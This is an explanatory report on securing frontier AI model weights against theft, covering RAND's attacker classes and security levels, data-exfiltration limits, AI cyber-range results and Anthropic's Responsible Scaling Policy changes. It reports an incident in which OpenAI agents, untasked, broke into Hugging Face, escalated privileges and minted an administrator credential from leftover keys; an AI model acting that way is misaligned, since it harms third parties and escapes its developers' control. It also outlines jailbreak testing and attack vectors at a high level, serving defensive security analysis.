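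*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, advises developers to estimate how much misuse risk would increase if someone gained unauthorised access to the model. They should consider the likely thieves' motives and skill, the threat from insiders, and, where relevant, the results of test break-ins. If a model relies on confidentiality, NIST recommends building it only when the developer has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. If that risk later rises, the developer should adjust or halt further development until the risk is under control. The guidance is voluntary, and each developer decides what is sufficient.

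Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists controls against weight theft in its summary, alongside classifiers, jailbreak fixes and user vetting, as protections against known types of chemical and biological weapons. It rates the overall risk as "very low but not negligible". This single rating does not show how much of the remaining risk comes from each route, such as weight theft or jailbreaks, which a developer would need to know to decide where to spend more effort.

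### Keeping a model internal

The theft route opens during training, as soon as there are weights worth stealing. Deciding not to release a model closes the product route to outsiders, but the weights can still be stolen. In the worked example, this decision lowers the total risk from 0.006 to 0.005, or by 17%. Releasing the model and halving the chance of a leak would reduce the risk by more than twice as much.

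Anthropic and OpenAI are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Mills (2026) describes these debates in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with them. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe that these models can be released safely.

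Much of the employees' concern is about controlling the models, which is a separate problem from theft, but Anthropic's response applies to both. A spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. Unlike a delayed release, a delay at that stage gives the company time to improve its security before the new weights exist.

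Anthropic already has a powerful model, Model 2, that it does not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff use it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and each of these is another set of weights to protect.

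Keeping a model internal may still make theft less likely, because the weights do not have to be on servers that customers can reach or in a partner's data centre, and outsiders may not know the model exists. If this halved the chance of a leak in the worked example, the total risk would fall from 0.006 to 0.0025, a reduction of about 58% rather than 17%.

Other effects work against this. Heavy internal use means keeping the weights on machines that accept requests from many employees and their AI agents. Substitution also becomes stronger, because an outsider who wants the abilities of an unreleased model has no service to jailbreak. A company may also be withholding the model because it is unusually dangerous. If U were twice as high and the chance of a leak were still 5%, the theft route alone would add 0.01 a year, more than the total for the released model.

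A company could avoid most of this by deleting an unreleased model or storing it offline, but not if its staff use the model every day.

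## Who could steal model weights, and what would stop them?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the standard scale for rating both the attackers who might steal model weights and the protections against them. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and national security agencies. It sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and protections into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 attacker.

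### Thirty-eight ways to get the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attacker could run hostile code on the company's machines, steal an employee's login, or break the system that checks logins. A badly protected extra copy of the weights would let the attacker go around the main defences. Some attacks are specific to AI, such as writing a prompt that makes the software around a model run the attacker's code. An attacker can also tap cables or pick up the faint signals that computers give off. The remaining categories are physical entry (from getting past a door lock to a military takeover), tampering with a supplier's product, and bribing or blackmailing an employee or planting one.

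Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations, and some are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, and a fix had been available for more than two years.

A strong defense against one method of theft does not make up for a weak defense against another. For example, good encryption will not protect the weights if an engineer who can decrypt them is bribed to hand them over.

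RAND also asked its experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with SL1 protections. Success here means getting closer to the weights, since reaching them may take several methods in a row. For bribery, the experts put the chance at no more than 20% for OC1 and OC2, 60% to 80% for OC3 and OC4, and over 80% for OC5. They thought planting a job candidate was unlikely to work for anyone below OC4. In all, they judged eight methods infeasible for OC1 through OC3 but feasible for OC4, OC5, or both.

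The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, but much less about states, whose operations mostly stay secret. RAND warns that its scores may be too low because of this secrecy.

### Attackers and security levels

Each level in the table includes all the controls from the levels above it in the table.

| Attacker | Skill and time | Budget | Examples | Level meant to stop it | Typical controls added |
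|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 | Two-step login, a log of who opened the weights, software updates within about two weeks |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 | Weights only on servers, physical security keys, outside break-in tests |
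| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 | Few central copies, restricted ways to use the weights, two-person approval, staff screening |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, with state support | Up to $10 million | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | SL4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption in use, approved software only |
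| OC5 | 1,000 people with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 | Complete isolation, armed guards, nobody alone with the system |

The classes describe operations, so the same attacker can appear in more than one. A skilled criminal gang runs an OC2 operation when it sends the same attack to thousands of companies, and an OC3 operation when it spends months on one target. A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5.

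Insiders fit awkwardly into RAND's attacker categories. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but starts with access that the syndicate would have to obtain. RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment. SL2 therefore does not cover insiders at all, although they are among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

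The levels are rough benchmarks, not certifications. RAND says that SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" their attackers, but only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers.

### How the main controls work, and what they cost

Having fewer copies gives a thief fewer places to look. At SL3, a company keeps the weights in a small number of central locations, and researchers cannot make their own copies. They use the weights through software that returns results without revealing the weights themselves. This software needs careful design, because even a function that returns one weight per call could let a thief copy the whole model by calling it a trillion times.

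RAND suggests letting at most 20 people copy the full weights and at most 50 work with them directly, on an isolated network. Some of its experts thought weights could never be secure unless access was limited to the low tens of people. Others called such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. These limits would seriously hinder people who study how models work inside, because popular tools for that research, and for debugging, read the weights directly. Researchers would have to rebuild the tools or work in an isolated room.

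Two-person approval means that one bribed engineer or one hijacked laptop is not enough to change the code that guards the weights. It works only if nobody can bypass it, so RAND requires that the system allow no overrides. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours, in case an attacker who controls several laptops tries to propose and approve a change overnight. Even a quick fix may therefore take a day to go live.

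### How long a copy would take

Weight files are large, so a company can slow a thief by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold them. Without a limit, a thief could copy the one-terabyte model from the earlier example over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in just over two hours.

One of RAND's options for SL3 lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights, but limits the server's output to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 285 years.

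A thief may not need the full terabyte. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the file. Many models also divide their weights among "experts" that handle different inputs, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might be enough to be dangerous. Together, these two reductions would leave 125 gigabytes to steal.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 125 gigabytes |
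|---|---|---|
| None, on a one-gigabit connection | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes |
| SL3 option: 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 36 years |
| SL3 option: 1 gigabyte a month for one researcher | 83 years | 10 years |
| The same quota for 50 researchers together | 20 months | 2.5 months |
| SL4: 5% of the model's size a year in total | 20 years | 2.5 years |
| SL5: 50 gigabytes a month in total | 20 months | 2.5 months |

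The individual quotas protect the weights only if an attacker controls few of the researchers' accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could take the smaller copy in about ten weeks. For SL3, RAND also suggests a total cap of 1% of the model's size a year, which would prevent this but leave each of the 50 researchers with about 17 megabytes a month.

The SL5 allowance works differently from the SL4 one, so it may not be as loose as it looks. SL4 limits a live connection that a thief might use unnoticed. At SL5, research happens on a network with no outside connection, and several people must approve anything that leaves it.

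Experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others expected them to be both ineffective and very disruptive. A cap of five per cent of a terabyte a year would allow about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or some 400 tokens of text, which is enough for a few dozen conversations at once. Compression would allow several times more, but still too little for a data centre with millions of customers. Capping each server separately would allow more traffic, but a thief could then take a different piece of the model from each server. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

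Limiting outgoing data also relies on the weights being large. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) points out that a valuable training secret may be only a couple of lines of code. No practical limit on outgoing data would stop someone from taking that.

### Controls on software, chips and buildings

At SL4, a machine with access to the weights runs only software that the security team has approved. This blocks most hostile programs, including ones hidden in a useful tool. But AI researchers build on large public libraries, each of which pulls in code from many other people. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review for this reason. The company would have to spend heavily on securing them or write its own, and researchers would have to wait for a review before trying a new library.

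Encryption normally protects files in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Someone who controls the machine at that moment may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this with a sealed area inside the chip, which creates its own key, never releases it, and runs only code that the company has audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights, computes the answer and sends out only the answer.

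RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next big step, but in mid-2024 the versions for AI chips were immature and did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip. For a product that rarely changes, the extra work may be modest. Confidential computing is harder to use in research, because an engineer who rewrites the code several times a day would need a new audit each time.

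Isolation is the simplest control to understand and probably the one that takes up the most research time. The company puts the weights on a network with no outside connection, disables the USB ports, and bans phones and laptops from the room. Engineers have to work there in person, without the internet or their usual tools. At SL5 they must also work with a trusted colleague present, and may not plug in an outside device even to fix a product that has stopped working.

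Isolated networks can still be breached. The sabotage software Stuxnet got into Iran's nuclear facilities, and RAND lists attacks on isolated networks among its 38 vectors. RAND therefore asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 needs two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Higher levels need more layers because stronger attackers have more zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker.

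Experts disagreed most about the most expensive measures. One view was that SL3 would be enough against every attacker, and another was that nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the second view is right, SL5 would delay a theft and make it more likely to be noticed, but would not keep the weights safe from a determined superpower.

### Why SL5 is a different kind of problem from SL4

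SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people that can veto product decisions, and standard cloud services probably cannot meet its requirements. But a rich company could get most of the way to SL4 by itself, with technology that exists or soon will.

SL5 calls for protections that no company could buy when RAND wrote. The main one is a sealed device that holds the weights, answers questions and allows limited further training, but has no way to output the weights. Organisations that certify websites already keep their most important secret keys in similar devices, but a large model is far bigger than a key and spans many chips that have to exchange data constantly. RAND knew of no working version for AI and left open how the chips would coordinate during training and how to stop a thief from reconstructing the weights from the device's answers. It concluded that SL5 was not yet possible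 and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Thiergart, who co-leads a task force of about 40 people from across the industry, makes the same distinction. SL5 requires coordination between companies and government, unlike the levels below it. She also doubts that companies could simply copy government practice. US security clearances take too long, many of the engineers are not US citizens, and strictly compartmentalising information would slow research too much. Few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She was unsure whether a company could even keep serving customers at SL5.

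The other difference is how long the measures take to put in place. A company can tighten its passwords this month, but it cannot quickly add shielding to a finished building or replace chips it has already installed. The first version of an SL5 standard, from 2026, has 43 controls and concentrates on constructing facilities, buying hardware and building up specialised teams, because these take longest. Its premise is that work must start now for SL5 to be an option by 2028 or 2029. A company that waits until its tests show that a model needs this protection will start too late.

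Nevo, first author of the *Securing AI Model Weights* report, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US government lead the work. The White House would coordinate defence, intelligence, energy and science agencies over two to three years. The agencies would fund research on tamper-resistant chips and on software that engineers can mathematically prove correct, develop faster staff screening, and warn companies about foreign threats. Every quarter, the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would stage practice attacks on important AI systems, using zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' logins.

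After a feasibility study, agencies would build small secure sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. Full-scale data centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them in partnership with companies, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

Nevo argues for public money because companies bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. Both reasons are convincing, but both would also discourage companies from using the new facilities. Nevo presents the plan as creating an option, with no obligation to move any model to SL5, which makes it easier to accept but does not solve the competitive problem. Nevo also suggests using the small sites as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be dangerous after training, but by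 then a spy may have copied the weights from an ordinary data centre.

### Has AI moved the scale?

RAND defined attackers by their people, time and money. If a model can do the work of skilled hackers, a small operation may be able to do what used to take a large one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for a model to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months on a much harder range called Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a security firm helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path.

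OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

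This operation's cost and duration fit RAND's OC1 category, which describes one person with limited expertise and no more than $1,000, but the work was far beyond such an attacker. Money and headcount are no longer a good guide to how well an attacker can move through a network and find its flaws.

However, the conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what a customer could do with the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders matters most for weight theft, because much of SL3 consists of detecting and responding to odd behaviour, and a good team would have plenty of time to do both during a 15-hour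 intrusion. The models also did not have to get a terabyte of data out past a limit on outgoing transfers.

Other tests suggest that models still can't do the hardest tasks. The security company Irregular sets models tasks on real software and hardware, including finding zero-days. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". OC5 operations presumably need work at that level or above.

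### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they got in using a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the site's data-processing system. They then gave themselves more privileges and moved through the internal network. The agents took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events.

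The agents were OpenAI's, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they were trying to complete tests of their hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and reached credentials for several internal systems. In a separate test the same day, another internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

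Hugging Face was a working company with its own security, so one objection to the simulated tests does not apply here. But the case shows little about what weak attackers could do, because the agents had OpenAI's computing power and a model unavailable to outsiders, and they started inside a leading AI company's network.

That starting point makes the episode more relevant to insider threats. Thiergart had argued a year earlier that companies should treat their models as a new kind of insider threat, and these agents behaved like one. SL3 requires companies to limit how many people can access the weights and to screen those people every six months. A company that runs thousands of agents on the same network also needs to limit what each agent can access, which background checks can't do.

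### What a weaker attacker gains

To use a model like Astra for theft, a weaker attacker first needs one without working safeguards. The attacker might get it through a jailbreak or an earlier theft, and a stolen model could then help to steal the next. In the long run, the most likely source is an open-weight model. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at hacking, and a later evaluation found a smaller gap. If the 6-to-10-month lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, anyone could download a model of similar ability by about the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on writing exploits, which suggests that open models are not far behind on at least part of the work.

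Even with such a model, an amateur would lack some of an OC3 attacker's advantages. A crime syndicate can spend months on an attack, and it has existing infrastructure and people who can offer an employee a bribe. An OC4 operation can intercept communications and rely on legal protection from a state. Many of the 38 vectors involve buildings, suppliers or people, and a model that is good at hacking helps much less with those.

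AI also helps stronger attackers. An OC3 budget of $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 runs at the median cost of the British test. RAND's scores give the chance that a single operation succeeds, so making many cheap attempts would raise the overall chance of success, though failed ones might alert the defenders. The most capable states already have excellent hackers, but only a limited number, and AI could let them attack more targets without putting less effort into each.

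The attacker classes can stay as they are, but the controls at each level may have to change. RAND placed each control at the lowest level whose attackers, by its 2024 estimates, had more than a 20% chance of using the method the control blocks. If a lone professional with a few thousand dollars can now find zero-days, protections against zero-days belong in SL2, and a company that meets the 2024 version of SL2 is less safe than SL2 was meant to make it. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, but Nevo expects them to be slower because they have to test and approve each new tool before relying on it.

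This change most weakens controls that depend on an attacker not finding a software flaw. It weakens a physical limit on a cable's capacity much less, since even a very good hacker cannot send data through the cable faster than the hardware allows. AI therefore strengthens the case for SL4's hardware controls, including at companies mainly worried about criminals.

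## How has Anthropic tied its safeguards to weight security?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other AI company had a policy of this kind. It promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. By July 2026 it had revised the policy eight times. Anthropic still treats misuse and weight theft as parts of one problem in the policy, but since February 2026 it has promised less protection against theft for future models.

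### The original pairing

The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a capability threshold, then Anthropic had to use a stricter set of protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Each level had a deployment standard, against misuse by customers and staff, and a security standard, against theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, matched standards to thresholds like this:

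| The model can... | Deployment standard | Security standard |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3, against thieves without state backing |
| Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4, not yet defined | ASL-4, not yet defined |
| Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | No new standard | ASL-3 |
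| Dramatically speed up AI progress | No new standard | At least ASL-4, against thieves backed by states |

For the two research thresholds, Anthropic also expected to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing goals of their own.

A model above the first weapons threshold needed both standards, and good classifiers could not make up for poor security. The rule applied to storing a model as well as deploying it, so Anthropic could not avoid the security standard by not releasing a dangerous model. If the company could not put a required protection in place immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime, which could mean restricting deployment and further training.

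Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describe this as a commitment to pause, but point out an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The 2024 version broadened this to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. In principle, all of Anthropic's commitments depended on what its competitors did, although many readers took them to be binding.

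### ASL-3 in May 2025

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established that the model needed this level. But Opus 4 clearly beat the company's previous best model on weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3, so it applied the level as a precaution. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

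Both standards followed from the view, which Anthropic's outside experts supported, that an attacker making such a weapon would need a model's help repeatedly. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which, like a stolen copy of the model, would give an attacker reliable help throughout the project. It did not try to block every isolated fact, such as the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin.

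To build the classifiers, Anthropic sorted uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, permissible but related to the threat, and clearly harmless. It generated artificial examples of each and trained language models to block the harmful exchanges and let the others through. At launch, these classifiers covered only biological weapons.

Anthropic tested the classifiers before the launch by offering rewards to people who could get past them. They and other testers found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked well, and Anthropic says it found effective fixes. It also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks, and planned to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of finding one. The test results are useful evidence because they come from people who were trying to make the safeguards fail.

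Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wants access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Staff computers run only approved software. Changes to the most sensitive code need extra review. Plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, also included fake model weights as bait for intruders.

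Anthropic calls most of these controls standard practice. The exception is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which it describes as more experimental. Of the controls, this one best exploits the size of the weights, but it was still preliminary in May 2025, when Anthropic began to rely on ASL-3. Anthropic expected to lower the limit over time until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights without being noticed, even after breaking into much of the company.

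The security standard covered criminals, terrorists, activist hackers, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and states that attack many targets at once. It did not cover states that target Anthropic in particular, nor about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. A revision that same month also excluded insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

The evidence for security was thinner than the evidence for the classifiers. Anthropic listed its controls, its security certifications, and the share of its employees who worked on security or related tasks, which was 5.2% against an expected 5% to 10%. It had commissioned outside audits, which led to important suggestions for improving the design, and had staged simulated attacks. It did not publish what the simulated attackers achieved, and it was still working to reduce the exceptions and bypasses in its own controls.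 Some of this secrecy is justified because a list of weaknesses would help a thief, but it left outsiders mostly having to trust that the security controls worked, whereas they could learn how the classifiers had failed.

The deployment standard also depended on weight security. It required tests showing that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that a model might be unable to pass these tests if its weights were released, because fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards easily. Fine-tuning would probably remove them just as easily from a stolen copy.

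### The February 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) counted ASL-3 as a success of the old policy, because the requirement had led the company to build better classifiers at reasonable cost. It was less happy with the thresholds. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped.

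Anthropic also worried that it might be unable to reach the higher levels alone. It gave weight security as an example, quoting RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

The SL5 example only partly supports the change. The old policy required at least ASL-4 security for the most advanced research models. Williams and Freund equate that standard with RAND's SL4, most of which a rich company could reach by itself. SL5 was relevant because Anthropic had warned that such models might need more than ASL-4, but the impossibility of SL5 doesn't justify dropping a commitment to SL4. The better reason for the change is that SL4 slows research, so a company that had to reach it before training its next model might fall behind.

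The collective-action argument at the centre of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused to improve its protections while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic did not think this had happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

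Version 3.0 therefore lists the steps Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do and, separately, the steps it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk reliably low. Anthropic does not commit to taking the industry-wide steps unilaterally. It also promises to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months.

The clearest weakening of weight security in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns the most capable models. Version 2.2 required protection against theft by states for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 makes that protection a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic itself plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on how to achieve it.

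Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic has weakened its future security commitments. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong protections and could relax them if competitors did not keep up. Under the new one, it starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them only if others do or if it has a clear lead. They also worry that dropping the implied promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

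Even so, Williams and Freund came to see the rewrite more favourably. Anthropic kept all its existing protections. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought an honest statement of its limits was better than a promise it would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive protections. Under the new policy, Anthropic has less reason to avoid admitting this, but the admission also achieves less.

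Zvi Mowshowitz is much more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that the policy doesn't require anything to happen before a release, and that a company that only has to make a "strong argument" to itself can always produce one when enough is at stake. He adds that if the industry list describes what it would take to keep people safe, then a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough.

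Anthropic partly answers this with three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make the strong argument it recommends to everyone. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match their protections, delaying if necessary. The third commitment is to make a significant effort to adopt any competitor's much better protection if it can do so at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay anything.

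The first of these commitments makes sense for weight security because a model far ahead of the others is the one most worth stealing, and its developer can most easily slow down. But Mowshowitz notes that the three commitments leave out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with worse protections. The collective-action argument was meant for that situation, and the policy leaves the decision in that case to Anthropic.

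### What version 3.4 asks for and what it promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the two lists. The table shows each list's entries on theft, along with the other main promises Anthropic makes for itself.

| Threshold | Recommended to the industry against theft | Promised by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections |
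| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Security roughly in line with SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses; warnings and proposals for policymakers |
| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Nothing specific to theft | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports |
| Automated research | Security roughly in line with SL4, plus controls on the most privileged insiders | Complete "moonshot" security research; keep and analyse records of all critical AI development |

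The threshold for known weapons covers models that can significantly help people with roughly an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals or relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

The old policy set a separate standard for each route. The new wording calls for one conclusion about both, which is closer to the two-route formula. The drawback is that a developer can argue for that conclusion in many ways, whereas the old standards listed specific things to do. Anthropic admits that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer outside bodies to judge whether such arguments are adequate.

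Anthropic expects the argument to require safeguards that are hard to jailbreak reliably, and "precautions against opportunistic theft", such as central control over software updates and outside applications. The policy does not define "opportunistic", but the word previously appeared in the ASL-2 security standard, which aimed to stop most opportunistic attackers, while ASL-3 aimed to stop most attackers of any kind. So for known weapons, Anthropic's own promise to maintain ASL-3 seems to go further on theft than the precaution it names for the industry. Anthropic expects to meet the full industry recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

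Anthropic changed its novel weapons threshold in May 2026. Version 3.0 described a model that could significantly help an expert-backed team make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Version 3.4 describes a model that would let a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading programmes do work that otherwise requires one of the few hundred best specialists in the world. The weapon must also be capable of causing harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

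Here Anthropic recommends making it unlikely that even well-funded and well-staffed attackers could cause a catastrophe with a jailbroken or stolen model. It says this would probably take security close to SL4, depending on how strong attackers outside a credible system of shared rules could plausibly be. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. This promise extends the classifiers to more kinds of request, but a developer could keep it without making the weights any harder to steal.

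The threshold for **misaligned AI systems** concerns models that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage important work, most likely inside an AI company. Anthropic does not address weight theft in its recommendation, but some of the measures it suggests, such as limiting what its models can access on internal systems, would also help protect the weights.

A model reaches the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress speeds up to about double the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. Version 2.2 had a lower threshold, which required ASL-3 security for a model that could replace one entry-level researcher. Version 3.4 has no such step, although Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding protections.

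For automated research, Anthropic recommends an argument that covers every user and thief, including those backed by the most powerful states, and again suggests security close to SL4. It also wants companies to prevent their most privileged employees, up to the chief executive, from using the model to cause a catastrophe. Developers that follow the same credible rules would not have to treat each other as potential thieves.

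Anthropic's own promises at this threshold are mostly to do work that could improve security. It will complete the research projects and use AI to search its development records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also promises to publish the results in Risk Reports and have outsiders review them. It says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. The gap between the two lists is widest at this threshold, where the models would be the most valuable to steal.

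### Crediting weight security in the February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy and the first Risk Report under it on the same day. The report's treatment of known chemical and biological weapons shows how the company takes security into account in practice.

Anthropic makes different arguments for its weaker and stronger models. In one trial, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those who also had Sonnet 4 without safeguards scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. Every plan still had critical failures. Anthropic keeps Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 because it thinks the model would add little risk even if attackers had full access to it. That argument doesn't rely on safeguards, so theft of the model's weights would not undermine it.

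Anthropic could not say this with confidence about Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. It therefore relied on ASL-3 protections, which included weight security and the classifiers.

The report then examines eight ways an attacker might get lasting help from the model, one of which is redacted. Anthropic considers the most likely to be a publicly known universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact. Two of the others involve theft. The attacker either steals the weights for personal use or uses an unguarded version that a thief has made widely available.

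In response to the first theft scenario, Anthropic says most attackers would find the weights very hard to steal. An appendix describes ten controls, including some that the 2025 activation report did not mention. For example, employees with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject even valid logins from outside approved networks. In the appendix, Anthropic again treats states and sophisticated insiders as out of scope, because defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

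For the other scenario, Anthropic adds that the thief would have to make the model generally available without the company noticing and shutting it down. This argument is weaker, because Anthropic might be able to close a website selling access to a stolen model but could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

The report has much more evidence about jailbreaks than about theft. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than 10% to 20% of days. By February 2026 it knew of none in more than six months, although fixing those its testers found privately had taken longer than it hoped. More than 100 people a month were trying to earn its rewards, which went up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The public version of the report includes a judgement that theft would be difficult, but no estimate of how likely it is.

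That gap matters more as jailbreaks become rarer, because the conclusion then depends more on the part of the argument with the least evidence.

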